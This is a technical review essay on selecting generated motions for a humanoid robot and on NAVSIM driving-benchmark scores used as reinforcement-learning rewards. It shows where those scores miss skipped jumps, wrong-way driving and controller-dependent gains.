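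Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example from language models. A model answers two questions ten times each, getting nine answers right on the easier question and one right on the harder. If every answer to the easier question is given a score of 1 and every answer to the harder one a score of 0, the AUROC is 0.9 over all 20 answers but 0.5 for either question alone, so the score can't help anyone pick the right answer. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) had already proposed measuring how well a score separates right from wrong answers to the same question. Memmesheimer and Behnke don't report an equivalent measure for motions, but the selection results suggest the same problem.

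They take this as an argument for simulating each candidate instead of using a learned substitute. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because their predictor was a plain average of six features, not trained to rank motions. Trunk lean alone had a higher AUROC (0.92) than that average.

### The 177 clips on the robot

After selection, 179 of the 200 prompts had a motion that the gate hadn't rejected. A further safety rule required the simulated pelvis to stay at least 0.5 m high, which excluded two kneeling motions. Memmesheimer and Behnke ran the other 177 once each, with the robot attached to a gantry that would catch it if it fell. All 177 ended with the robot standing. They later repeated some of the safer motions without the gantry, and the robot stayed up in those too.

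The robot also moved much as it had in simulation. For the 134 clips with controller logs, the average joint error was 0.114 radians on the robot and 0.115 in simulation, and the errors for individual clips correlated at r = 0.94. This is strong evidence that MuJoCo predicts how SONIC will behave on a G1 when it follows similar motions. The physics is independent of the evaluator that selected the motions, but the controller and the definition of a fall are the same.

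The robot test provides much less evidence about the motions that the gate rejected, because none of the 21 prompts without an upright candidate reached the robot. Doctors face a similar problem when only patients with a positive screening test get the definitive examination. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate screening, where men with a low blood marker don't usually have a biopsy, so nobody knows how many of them have cancer. Medical statisticians call this partial verification bias, which *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* defines. Corrections for it work poorly when a study has found few cases that the screening test missed. Here, the missed cases would be good motions that the gate rejected, and the robot trials found none because they included hardly any rejected motions.

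Memmesheimer and Behnke tried the two kneeling motions on the robot after lowering the height limit. Both times the robot went down unsteadily and didn't recover. This supports the height limit, but it doesn't test whether the simulator correctly rejected other motions as falls, because it had classified these two as upright. The simulator was therefore wrong about two of the 179 motions it approved, and the height limit caught both.

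The missing trials also prevent calculating how much of the gain transferred. After selection, the robot stayed standing for at least 177 of the 200 prompts, or 88.5%, but its success rate without selection is unknown. If the 33 first motions that made the simulated robot fall would also have made the real one fall, nearly all of the gain transferred. If the real robot would have stayed upright for most of them, selection achieved little. Running a random sample of rejected motions on the gantry would help settle this.

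One trial per clip is too few to show whether each motion is reliable. With 177 successes in 177 trials, the average success rate for motions like these is probably at least 98%, but a motion that fails one time in ten would still usually pass its only trial.

### Jumps that stayed on the ground

An operator labelled 21 of the 177 clips unstable because the robot wobbled or didn't do what the prompt asked. In 15 of the 19 clips in the "ballistic" category, which includes jumps, the robot never left the ground. Yet this category had shown the largest gain in simulation, where selection raised success from 15 to 19 of 20 prompts. If all 21 unstable clips count as failures, the robot succeeded on 156 of the original 200 prompts, or 78%.

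The scoring rule makes this easy to miss. If the robot stands through a jump, its pelvis is too low compared with the reference, but the rule calls this a collapse only if the gap exceeds 0.30 m for more than half a second. A body in free flight that rises by H metres spends

2 · √(2(H − 0.30)/g)

seconds above the 0.30 m mark, where g is 9.81 m/s². This exceeds half a second only if H is more than about 0.61 m. The robot can therefore leave out any lower jump and still count as upright. Memmesheimer and Behnke's second rule, which they use to score motions such as push-ups, has no half-second allowance, but it still accepts a robot that leaves out a jump of less than 0.30 m. The limit that Luo and colleagues use for SONIC, 0.25 m, has the same gap for lower jumps. The average joint error doesn't help much because it measures joint angles, and a robot can bend and straighten its legs on cue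 without taking off.

Retargeting may have removed the jumps before the tracker ran. The retargeting program takes the robot's orientation and horizontal movement from the person, but Memmesheimer and Behnke mention no vertical movement, and they describe the resulting reference as "grounded". For ballistic prompts, the measured match with the text also fell to zero after retargeting, before any simulation. If the reference no longer contained the jump, SONIC may have followed it correctly, and the close agreement between simulation and robot would then be expected. Foot heights for the reference, the simulation and the robot would show where each jump was lost, but the paper does not report any.

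Humanoid hardware can certainly jump. *BeyondMimic* (2025) demonstrated jumping spins on a real humanoid, and Luo and colleagues list jumping among SONIC's abilities.

A better measure of tracking quality would help only if the reference still contained the jump. Liu, Qi and colleagues trained a network on judgements by robotics researchers who watched pairs of simulated robots follow the same motion. Its score agreed with the researchers' preferences in 91% of new pairs, compared with 80% for average joint error, which Memmesheimer and Behnke use to break ties in their selection. But the network compares the robot with its reference, not with the prompt, so it would miss a jump that retargeting had removed.

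The missing jumps also make another encouraging result harder to interpret. The simulated robot's maximum pelvis tilt separated the unstable clips from the stable ones with an AUROC of 0.94. The unstable label covers both wobbling and failing to follow the prompt, and as many as 15 of the 21 clips may have received it because the robot didn't jump, so the tilt may partly have identified the jumping prompts.

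### Did selection change the meaning?

Selection could favour bland motions that are easy to follow, so Memmesheimer and Behnke scored how well the motions matched their prompts. They used the standard HumanML3D encoders, which played no part in selection. For R@1, they compared each motion with 32 prompts, so random guessing would score about 0.03.

| Motions | R@1 as generated | R@1 after retargeting | R@1 after execution |
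|---|---|---|---|
| First motion for each prompt | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Motion selected in simulation | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Human recordings | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The selected motions score slightly lower at every stage, but the largest difference is about eight of 192 prompts, which chance could explain. Selection barely changed the average distance between motion and prompt, which went from 2.82 to 2.84 for motions as generated and from 6.46 to 6.43 after execution. Memmesheimer and Behnke reasonably conclude that selection did little harm to the motions' meaning.

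The scores after execution can't support much more than that. Even real human movements have their scores fall almost to chance once the program has transferred them to the robot, because the encoders learned from human bodies. With scores already that low, further damage could easily go undetected. The operator's remark that the robot didn't jump is more informative than any of these scores.

### TEXEDO's learned substitute for simulation

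*TEXEDO* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also generates several motions and selects one for SONIC to execute, but it trains both the generator and the selector. It trains the generator on human motions already adapted to the G1. The selector has a feasibility network, trained on the results of earlier SONIC simulations, and a text network that measures how well a motion matches its prompt. Scoring 32 candidates takes about 15 milliseconds for feasibility and 12 for text.

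The feasibility network predicts whether the tracker will succeed (y, either 1 or 0), how smoothly it will follow the motion (q, from 0 to 1) and how much of the motion it will complete (c, from 0 to 1). A formula combines these into

quality = y · (1 + 0.4q)/1.4 + (1 − y) · 0.6 · c · q

In training, a successful attempt scores at least 0.71 and a failed one at most 0.6, so every success ranks above every failure. For a new motion, the network's estimated probability of success replaces y. The selector discards motions with a predicted quality of 0.8 or less, then picks the remaining motion that best matches the text.

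This network can both recognise failures in general and rank motions for the same prompt. Its AUROC for success was 0.979. For prompts with both successes and failures, the rank correlation between predicted and simulated quality was 0.674, so it ordered about 84% of pairs correctly if there were no ties. Only 46 of the 9,116 test prompts had no successful candidate. If those counts come from the same sets of 32 candidates as the main results, choosing by predicted feasibility recovered about 96% of the possible gain in success. A learned substitute can therefore work well, but it needs evidence that it ranks motions correctly within prompts as well as a high AUROC.

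The table shows the results of each way of choosing motions from TEXEDO's generator and from Kimodo, a separate generator that wasn't used to train the selector. Two vision-language models scored videos of the simulated robot from 1 to 10 on how well its motion matched the prompt.

| Choice from 32 candidates | Success, TEXEDO | Text score, TEXEDO | Success, Kimodo | Text score, Kimodo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
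| No selection, one motion | 87.3% | 5.72 | 93.7% | 4.82 |
| Feasibility only | 99.0% | 4.92 | 95.5% | 5.02 |
| Text match only | 88.5% | 6.11 | 94.2% | 5.72 |
| Feasibility limit, then text match | 98.4% | 6.05 | 95.4% | 5.38 |

The success rates are not independent of the selector, because its feasibility network learned from SONIC in MuJoCo and the test also uses SONIC in MuJoCo. The text scores, which measure how well motions match their prompts, are a better check because the models that judged the videos had no role in selection. Choosing for feasibility alone lowered these scores for motions from TEXEDO's generator. Cao and colleagues attribute this to conservative motions, a risk that *GenTrack* also mentions for feedback from physics. With Kimodo, the text score rose slightly, so the effect depends on the generator.

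Memmesheimer and Behnke tested TEXEDO's generator on their own 200 prompts, with their own simulation and rules. The first motion it generated for each prompt stayed upright 97.0% of the time, and choosing the best of eight raised this only to 98.0%. So training the generator on robot motions gave a much larger improvement than selection had given MoMask. The rate was 97.9% on the 94 prompts whose source motions were absent from the generator's training data, so memorisation doesn't explain the result.

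The trained generator succeeded on 93% of squats and bends, up from MoMask's 57% after selection. Part of this gain may come from bending less, as the robot's pelvis went down only to 0.55 m, compared with 0.35 m for MoMask's motions. The text scores after execution were almost the same for both generators, but they were close to chance, so they can't show whether the shallower squats still matched the prompts. The gate also rejected 22 of the trained generator's first motions, although only six ended in a fall, and its stated rule doesn't explain the difference.

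Cao and colleagues ran 30 selected motions on a physical G1, and all of them succeeded, which again meant that the robot finished without a fall or an early stop. In their introduction, they mention gains over unselected motions on the robot, but their results include figures only for selected ones. One successful prompt was "spinning in a circle in the air". The robot's acceleration error on it was about four times the average for the 30 clips, and the reported results don't show whether its feet left the floor.

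## A driving benchmark score used as a reward: NAVSIM

The humanoid projects mostly used their own tests, which makes their results hard to compare. In automated driving, many research groups optimise the same public score, which comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark that tests driving plans in short simulations (*NAVSIM*, 2024). *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured what else changed as the score went up, using the released versions of several planners that had been optimised for it.

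### How NAVSIM scores a plan

Each planner in these experiments is a neural network that takes camera images, the car's motion and a navigation command, and outputs a path for the next four seconds. The scenes come from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded city driving. NAVSIM's main test set, navtest, contains 12,146 scenes, and a harder set, navhard, contains 450.

NAVSIM simulates each plan before scoring it. A path-following controller called a linear quadratic regulator (LQR) chooses the steering and acceleration, weighing distance from the planned path against the effort of correction. A simple model that treats the car as a bicycle then computes its motion ten times a second. Other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the car does. *BLUE* (2026), a paper on another planner, points out that NAVSIM doesn't query the planner again during the four-second simulation, so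 the planner never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes.

The Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS, combines five sub-scores:

- **NC** (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits one static object, and 0 otherwise.
- **DAC** (drivable-area compliance) is 1 if every corner of the car stays on the drivable surface, and 0 otherwise.
- **TTC** (time to collision) is 1 if the car, projected forward at constant speed and heading, always stays more than 0.9 seconds from a collision, and 0 otherwise.
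- **EP** (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route as a share of what a reference planner could safely cover.
- **C** (comfort) is 1 if acceleration, jerk and turning stay within fixed limits, and 0 otherwise.

The formula is

PDMS = NC · DAC · (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

Suppose a plan passes every check and covers 24 metres where the reference planner would cover 30. Its progress is 0.8, so its PDMS is (5 + 4 + 2)/12, or about 0.92. If the same drive came too close to a collision, the score would drop to 0.50, and if one corner of the car left the road, it would drop to 0. A car that never moved would get 7/12, or about 0.58, if nothing else went wrong. Standing still, which earned a humanoid full marks for tracking, loses points here, but it still scores higher than the 24-metre drive with a near miss.

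*SimWAM* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists a PDMS of 0.948 for the recorded human drivers. These drivers get full marks for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. They lose points almost entirely on progress, because the reference planner would have driven further. A planner can therefore make up for a few unsafe plans by driving further than a person would. DrivoR, the planner from *Driving on Registers* (2026), also reached 0.948 when Zhu and colleagues tested it.

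### From score to training signal

ReCogDrive, a planner built on a vision-language model, comes in 2B and 8B versions. It first learns to imitate human driving and is then trained with reinforcement learning, using PDMS as the reward. NoRD is trained in the same two stages, but it can only choose from a fixed set of trajectories derived from human driving. Qwen-Drive uses a modified reward that gives progress a weight of 6, time to collision a weight of 4 and comfort a weight of 2, and adds a term for staying close to the human driver's path. According to the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), most reinforcement learning of this kind now uses GRPO, the algorithm also used to train the RLPF motion generator.

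GTRS-Dense uses the score as a distillation target, so a network learns to predict the scores that the simulator would give. *FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains how researchers produce such labels. They simulate 8,192 typical four-second trajectories in each of about 103,000 training scenes, which comes to some 850 million short drives. The network learns from the consequences of many bad plans as well as good ones, which human recordings alone can't provide. However, Li and colleagues found that high-reward plans tend to lie right at the edge of the hard constraints. When they asked an early version of their own generator for higher rewards, its overall performance got worse because it gave up safety for progress.

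TOAD optimises the score while the car is driving. It can't compute the real PDMS because the other road users' future movements are unknown, so it searches for a path with a high predicted score. The version for the original NAVSIM starts with 64 proposals from DrivoR and 64 random variations. It then uses the cross-entropy method: in each of ten rounds, it draws 64 candidates, keeps the best eight and centres the next draw on them. Penalties discourage uncomfortable paths and paths far from the starting point. The car follows the resulting path only if its predicted score is higher than that of the best original proposal. As in best-of-N selection, the network's weights don't change, but the search can find paths that the planner never proposed.

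### Changes that barely affect the score

To find out which changes in driving PDMS fails to register, Zhu and colleagues divide the scoring into four stages. For a planned path u,

score = G(h(m(T(u))))

where T turns the plan into simulated motion, m measures that motion, h converts the measurements into sub-scores and G combines them. A difference between two plans can disappear at any of these stages.

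NAVSIM calculates a sub-score for driving on the correct side of the road, but PDMS gives it a weight of zero. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of paths across 37 navhard scenes. One path in each pair followed the route, and the other ran parallel to it at the same speeds in an oncoming lane. The wrong-way paths covered an average of 8.80 metres against traffic, but the mean difference in PDMS was only 0.00002. If PDMS had treated direction as a gate, as it does road-keeping, the wrong-way paths would have scored 0.797 lower.

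All the other sub-scores matched within each pair by design, so the experiment measures the gap in the formula, not how often planners exploit it. On a busy road, driving on the wrong side would usually lower the collision scores because of oncoming cars. Still, both ReCogDrive planners drove on the wrong side slightly more after reinforcement learning. In TOAD's search on navhard, the candidate with the highest predicted score gained 0.008 in PDMS after one round, while its direction score fell from 0.94 to 0.91. The path that TOAD actually drives had a higher direction score, 0.931 after ten rounds, because of the penalties and the final check.

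Comfort has a weight in the score, but its threshold is so lenient that plans almost never fail. Across 24 planner configurations, they failed the comfort test in 410 of 291,504 evaluations, or 0.14%. One of the six comfort checks can't fail because the vehicle model always outputs a sideways acceleration of zero. PDMS also does little to separate good plans. DiffusionDrive v2 generates 800 candidate plans per scene, and in 274 of the 450 navhard scenes, several candidates tied for the highest score, with an average of about 147 candidates per tie.

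A difference within the passing range isn't necessarily a problem. After reinforcement learning, the average peak forward jerk of Plan-R1, a planner tested on nuPlan's own simulator, rose from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³ with replayed traffic. NAVSIM's limit for forward jerk is 4.13 m/s³, so passengers might well not mind the increase. Zhu and colleagues also replaced the pass-or-fail comfort score with three continuous ones. DiffusionDrive v2 kept its lead over v1 on all three, though the strictest reduced that lead by a quarter to a third.

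The controller hides more. Heading jitter measures how unsteadily a planned path turns. If θᵢ is the direction of the path in the i-th half-second segment,

jitter = Σᵢ |θᵢ₊₁ − 2θᵢ + θᵢ₋₁|

A steady curve with headings of 0, 5, 10 and 15 degrees has zero jitter, while a wobble of 0, 5, 0 and 5 degrees has 20 degrees of jitter. Zhu and colleagues smoothed DiffusionDrive v2's plans by replacing each interior point with the average of itself and its two neighbours. This removed 70% of the jitter on navhard and 74% on another set of difficult scenes. PDMS changed by −0.003 and +0.007 respectively, and neither change was distinguishable from zero.

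If the real car has a similar controller, its passengers won't feel the jitter, and Zhu and colleagues agree that good tracking isn't a fault in a benchmark. But a reward that barely responds to jitter does little to discourage it during training, and the jitter may matter when something other than this controller executes the plan.

### ReCogDrive-2B before and after

The table compares navtest results for the imitation version of ReCogDrive-2B and the version after reinforcement learning. Outside intersections, the car fails lane keeping if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of its route for two seconds. Smoothing displacement is the furthest that the smoothing just described moves any planned point.

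| Measure | Effect on PDMS | Imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDMS | – | 0.863 | 0.905 |
| Driving direction | none | 0.980 | 0.967 |
| Lane keeping | none | 0.860 | 0.802 |
| Heading jitter | only through execution | 0.50 rad | 1.69 rad |
| Smoothing displacement | only through execution | 0.105 m | 0.288 m |
| Largest gap between planned and simulated position | none | 0.575 m | 0.893 m |
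| Peak planned acceleration | only through execution | 1.14 m/s² | 2.84 m/s² |
| Peak simulated acceleration | pass or fail | 0.88 m/s² | 1.20 m/s² |

The rise in PDMS is far too large to be due to chance, with a 95% interval of 0.035 to 0.050 when whole recordings are resampled. It also appears on test scenes, so the planner hasn't merely memorised its training examples. Yet every other measure in the table got worse. Planned acceleration rose by about 150% but simulated acceleration by only 36%, so most of the extra harshness did not appear in the simulated motion that NAVSIM scores.

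The larger ReCogDrive changed in much the same way. Qwen-Drive changed less. Its jitter rose only from 0.48 to 0.55, and its simulated car followed the plan more closely than before. But its smoothing displacement almost doubled, mainly because the points became unevenly spaced along the path, so the planned speed fluctuated. When Zhu and colleagues evened out the speeds, the largest change in planned speed fell by nearly half, while PDMS fell by only 0.0002.

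### The same planners under exact playback

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the gains depended on the execution interface, the component that turns a planned path into simulated motion. They ran the planners in a closed loop, where each planner replans from wherever its driving has taken the car. They used the simulator from World Engine, a training system that rebuilds recorded scenes in three dimensions and renders what the cameras would see from the car's new position. Each of the 288 scenes lasts four seconds, with a new plan every half second. The scenes are hard because World Engine's developers selected them from their own planner's failures. Other road users replay their recorded movements.

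With one interface, NAVSIM's controller and bicycle model drive the car. With the other, exact playback, the simulator places the car at the position and speed planned for half a second later. The planner's first plan in each scene was identical under both interfaces, so any difference in score comes from how the simulator executes the plans and from what the planner does next.

If ΔS is the score after optimisation minus the score before, the interaction is

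I = ΔS(controller) − ΔS(playback)

It is zero if the interface makes no difference to the gain.

| Planner | Change with controller | Change with playback | Interaction (95% interval) | PDMS with controller | PDMS with playback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.218 | −0.236 | 0.454 (0.377 to 0.533) | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.158 | −0.200 | 0.358 (0.274 to 0.436) | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
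| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 | 0.525 (0.448 to 0.603) | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 | 0.030 (−0.044 to 0.102) | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |
| TOAD | +0.073 | +0.093 | −0.020 (−0.062 to 0.022) | 0.843 → 0.916 | 0.761 → 0.854 |

For both sizes of ReCogDrive and for Qwen-Drive, reinforcement learning improved results with the controller and made them much worse with playback. The 95% intervals for all six changes exclude zero. For Qwen-Drive, the number of scenes in which the car left the road fell from 66 to 27 with the controller and rose from 26 to 111 with playback.

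The imitation versions of all three planners scored higher with playback than with the controller, and only the versions trained by reinforcement learning scored lower, so playback isn't simply a harder test. When Zhu and colleagues fixed Qwen-Drive's first plan for the full four seconds, switching from the controller to playback changed the optimised version's score by only −0.005, with an interval from −0.035 to 0.024, so executing one plan exactly does little harm. The score falls when the planner keeps making new plans from the positions and speeds that playback returns.

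Qwen-Drive's speeds show how this can happen. Under playback, the change in the car's speed from one plan to the next has two parts:

change in speed = slowdown or speed-up already in the old plan + revision by the new plan

Suppose the old plan has the car at 6 m/s after half a second and 5.5 m/s after one second. Playback sets the car to 6 m/s. The new plan should then have the car at about 5.5 m/s at its next step, but it has the car at 8 m/s. The car therefore speeds up by 2 m/s, with the old plan contributing −0.5 m/s and the revision +2.5 m/s.

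In an earlier set of playback runs, 82.6% of the optimised planner's plans included a slowdown of this kind. Yet in 196 of 287 scenes, all seven speed revisions were upwards. The average revision was +2.18 m/s, compared with −0.26 m/s for the imitation version. In one scene, the optimised planner's car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road at a junction. The imitation version reached the same junction about eight seconds later at 3.3 m/s and stayed on the road. With the controller, the optimised planner still revised its speed upwards, but by 0.58 m/s on average.

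ReCogDrive developed a different oddity, more often planning to move the car forwards and then back again. In the earlier playback runs, 36% of the optimised 2B model's plans did this with a backward movement of at least 5 cm, twice the share for the imitation-trained version. For the 8B model, optimisation raised the share from 8% to 35%.

The cause of the reversals is still unknown. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the controller may filter out variations in the plan that are harmful under playback, but they haven't identified which ones. Rough steering can't fully explain the reversals, since Qwen-Drive had the largest one and its jitter hardly increased. Its uneven planned speeds are a more likely cause, because playback feeds the speed at one instant of the plan directly back to the planner. Playing back the same plans with smoothed speeds would test this. The rendered images don't seem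 to be the cause. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the recorded images with rendered ones at the start of each scene, the scores of both versions of Qwen-Drive fell by about the same amount, although the images could still have a different effect later in a drive.

A real car can't jump to its planned position, so the controller is the more realistic of the two interfaces, and the results don't show that reinforcement learning made these planners worse on the road. But a gain measured with one controller can depend completely on that controller, as it did here, and a real car's controller won't be identical to NAVSIM's. The intervals cover variation between recordings but not between training runs, because Zhu and colleagues tested only the released version of each model. They haven't repeated the interface comparison with traffic that reacts to the car, though in their earlier playback runs,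 reactive traffic didn't reverse the direction of any change.

### Why NoRD kept its gain

NoRD's PDMS on navtest rose from 0.738 to 0.846, the largest gain of any planner. Driving direction, lane keeping, jitter and smoothing displacement also improved, while the gap between planned and simulated positions stayed about the same. In the closed loop, 84% of NoRD's gain remained when playback replaced the controller.

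Most of NoRD's improvement came from breaking fewer hard rules. The share of navtest scenes in which it passed both gates rose from 81.7% to 92.3%, while its average progress in the scenes it passed was almost unchanged. Its planned paths became slightly shorter and slower. The reported progress score still rose by 0.091, because PDMS counts progress as zero for any plan that fails a gate:

reported progress = share of plans that pass × average progress of those that pass

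This gives 0.817 × 0.846 ≈ 0.69 before training and 0.923 × 0.847 ≈ 0.78 after. A reader who saw only the higher progress score might wrongly conclude that NoRD had learned to drive further.

A low starting point leaves more real mistakes to correct, and NoRD scored lower on navtest after reinforcement learning than ReCogDrive-2B did before it. Perhaps training first corrects real mistakes and relies on gaps in the score only once those run out, much as true performance rises before it falls in the geometric account by Karwowski and colleagues. If so, NoRD may not have reached the turning point. A low starting point isn't necessary for a gain to hold up in playback, since TOAD's gain also did and its base planner had the highest score of all. But TOAD uses a search with explicit penalties, so it provides little evidence about how reinforcement learning would affect a strong planner.

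The fixed vocabulary is the other obvious candidate. Reinforcement learning can change which human-derived path NoRD selects, but it can't produce a path that no person would drive. NoRD's plans still weren't especially smooth, with a jitter of 0.78 after training, compared with 0.50 for ReCogDrive-2B before reinforcement learning. If the vocabulary helps, it's probably by limiting how far training can change the plans. A looser constraint wasn't enough for Qwen-Drive, whose training rewarded it for staying near the human path and explored only smooth variations.

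NoRD has both the low baseline and the vocabulary, so its results can't separate their effects. Zhu and colleagues treat the vocabulary as a possible explanation that would need matched experiments. One could restrict ReCogDrive to a similar vocabulary, or start NoRD's reinforcement learning from a stronger imitation model.

Although NoRD's gain lasted, it was not the best planner under playback. Its optimised version scored 0.672, above the optimised versions of ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive (0.398 to 0.490) but below their imitation versions (0.688 to 0.787).

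### Whether the broader NAVSIM-v2 score restores validity

NAVSIM-v2 adds several of the missing measures. Its Extended Predictive Driver Model Score, or EPDMS, turns driving direction (DDC) and traffic-light compliance (TLC) into gates. It also adds lane keeping (LK) and replaces the old comfort score with two new ones:

EPDMS = NC · DAC · DDC · TLC · (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

History comfort (HC) applies the comfort limits to the car's recorded past and simulated future together. Extended comfort (EC) checks whether two successive plans lead to similar motion over the period they both cover. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also describes a filter that removes the planner's penalty for breaking a rule if the human driver broke the same rule in that scene.

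Zhu and colleagues first rescored the existing navtest plans with EPDMS, which changes only the scoring rule. They then ran four pairs of planners through NAVSIM-v2's official two-stage test, which requires new plans. The first stage uses the 450 original navhard scenes. The second uses 5,462 synthetic scenes that show what the car might have seen had it ended up somewhere else. As *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains, the final score for a scene is

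first-stage EPDMS × weighted average of second-stage EPDMS

with weights based on how close each synthetic scene is.

| Planner | PDMS gain | EPDMS gain, same plans | Gain transfer | EPDMS gain, two-stage test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.042 | 0.019 | 45% | −0.008 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.035 | 0.017 | 49% | −0.008 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.026 | 0.019 | 73% | +0.003 |
| DiffusionDrive v1 to v2 | 0.029 | 0.003 | 10% | not tested |
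| NoRD | 0.108 | 0.097 | 90% | +0.079 |

ReCogDrive keeps about half of its gain when the scoring rule changes, and DiffusionDrive keeps almost none. In the two-stage test, ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive show no clear gain, since their intervals include zero, while NoRD still shows one, with an interval from 0.048 to 0.112. The same three planners therefore stand out under EPDMS as in the playback experiment, even though EPDMS still uses NAVSIM's controller.

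A drop in extended comfort probably explains much of this. For ReCogDrive-2B, it fell from 0.764 to 0.329 in the first stage. Extended comfort has a weight of 2 in 16, so that drop can lower the score by up to 0.055 points. The rescored gain on the same 450 scenes had been 0.077, but in the first stage of the official test it was zero. For Qwen-Drive, the fall in extended comfort can account for up to 0.059 of the 0.065 lost. The measure seems to reflect the same inconsistency between successive plans that sent Qwen-Drive off the road under playback. The official test also replaced the recorded camera images with rendered ones, which may have caused some of the loss.

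EPDMS works well as a check on planners that other groups optimised for PDMS, but it might not remain valid as a reward. TOAD offers a little evidence that it would. When its search objective included driving direction, direction compliance rose very slightly instead of falling. But EPDMS still has thresholds, and in 269 of the 450 navhard scenes, several of DiffusionDrive v2's candidates tied for the highest EPDMS, almost as many scenes as with PDMS. A planner trained on EPDMS would be under pressure to make successive plans agree, but it could still rely on the controller, which smooths each plan before scoring.

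The planners that Zhu and colleagues tested also scored only 0.18 to 0.31 on the two-stage test. *DriveFuture* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reported 0.555 on the same test, the highest score on the navhard leaderboard in April 2026. Stronger planners may respond to optimisation differently.

### How well NAVSIM predicts Bench2Drive results

A benchmark that tests single plans is useful mainly if it predicts how a planner will do over a whole drive. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares NAVSIM with Bench2Drive, which tests planners on 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. In Bench2Drive, the planner controls the car for the whole route and other vehicles react to it. Its driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle.

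Among eight planners with published results on both benchmarks, the rank correlation between PDMS and the driving score was 0.90, and PDMS put 25 of the 28 possible pairs in the same order as the driving score. PDMS is clearly a better guide than an older measure, the distance between the planned path and the human's, which had a rank correlation of only −0.36 with the driving score among seven planners. A negative correlation is expected, since a smaller distance is supposed to be better, but one this weak could easily be chance. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the paper behind NAVSIM-v2, likewise reports that its two-stage score correlates strongly with closed-loop results in nuPlan's simulator.

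Two of the three misordered pairs involve SafeDrive, which ranks third on PDMS but fifth on Bench2Drive, despite having the best scores for collisions, road-keeping and time to collision. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overcautious driving, which they say Bench2Drive penalises. That explanation doesn't fit their data well, because SafeDrive makes more progress on NAVSIM than both planners that overtake it, and the version of the driving score they use reports slow driving separately instead of penalising it.

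Progress was the best single predictor of the driving score, with a rank correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.45 for avoiding collisions. All eight planners scored between 97.8% and 99.5% on avoiding collisions, which leaves little variation to correlate with the driving score, so the comparison doesn't show that progress matters more than safety. Wang and colleagues also note that repeated runs of the same planner on Bench2Drive can differ by about five points out of 100, and that the planners differ in their sensors and network designs.

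Even a perfect correlation between PDMS and closed-loop scores across planners wouldn't show that PDMS is a safe reward. Better planners tend to do better on both tests for many reasons, so PDMS could rank finished planners well and still be a poor target for improving any one of them. Developers need to know whether raising one planner's PDMS through training also raises its closed-loop score. ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive reported opposite results on this question, depending on the interface.

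### World Engine: training in a closed loop

One remedy is to train the planner on the consequences of its own plans. *World Engine* (2026) starts with a planner trained by imitation and finds 5,340 training scenes in which the planner fails. It rebuilds these scenes in its simulator and adds variations in traffic, such as a car that cuts in. The planner drives through them, and reinforcement learning improves it using a reward with the same two gates and the same weights (5, 5 and 2) as PDMS.

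The table compares several kinds of training on the 288 difficult test scenes. A closed-loop run succeeds if the car drives for four seconds without colliding or leaving the road.

| Training | PDMS, single plan | PDMS, closed loop | Success, closed loop | Progress, closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.471 | 0.610 | 73.7% | 0.467 |
| Reinforcement learning on ordinary recordings | 0.494 | 0.602 | 69.6% | 0.510 |
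| Reinforcement learning on difficult recordings | 0.592 | 0.628 | 73.4% | 0.519 |
| Synthetic replays of difficult scenes | 0.627 | 0.632 | 87.2% | 0.325 |
| Closed-loop driving, no added traffic variations | 0.619 | 0.673 | 78.0% | 0.567 |
| Full World Engine | 0.598 | 0.701 | 88.9% | 0.477 |

Reinforcement learning on difficult recordings raised the single-plan score by 0.121 but the closed-loop score by only 0.018. The full system raised them by 0.127 and 0.091. The two kinds of PDMS measure progress against different references, so the ratio of closed-loop gain to single-plan gain is only approximate, but it is much higher for the full system. Training on the planner's own driving evidently helps its gains carry over to the closed loop.

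The synthetic replays raised the success rate almost as much as the full system did, but progress fell by 30%. Someone who looked only at the success rate would miss this drop. A car that hangs back is less likely to hit anything in four seconds, just as a humanoid that stands still is unlikely to fall.

World Engine's planner, like NoRD, chooses from a fixed vocabulary of trajectories. None of its versions lost more than 0.01 in closed-loop PDMS, whereas ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive lost at least 0.20 under playback. This fits the idea that a fixed vocabulary limits such losses, although the planners differ in many other ways.

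The closed-loop test isn't independent of the full system's training because both use the same simulator and the same two gates, although the test has new scenes and simpler rules for the other vehicles. It is also unclear which execution interface produced the results. *World Engine* describes a path-following controller, but Zhu and colleagues report that the released code uses playback. Given how much the interface mattered for other planners, anyone comparing results with World Engine's needs to know which interface it used.

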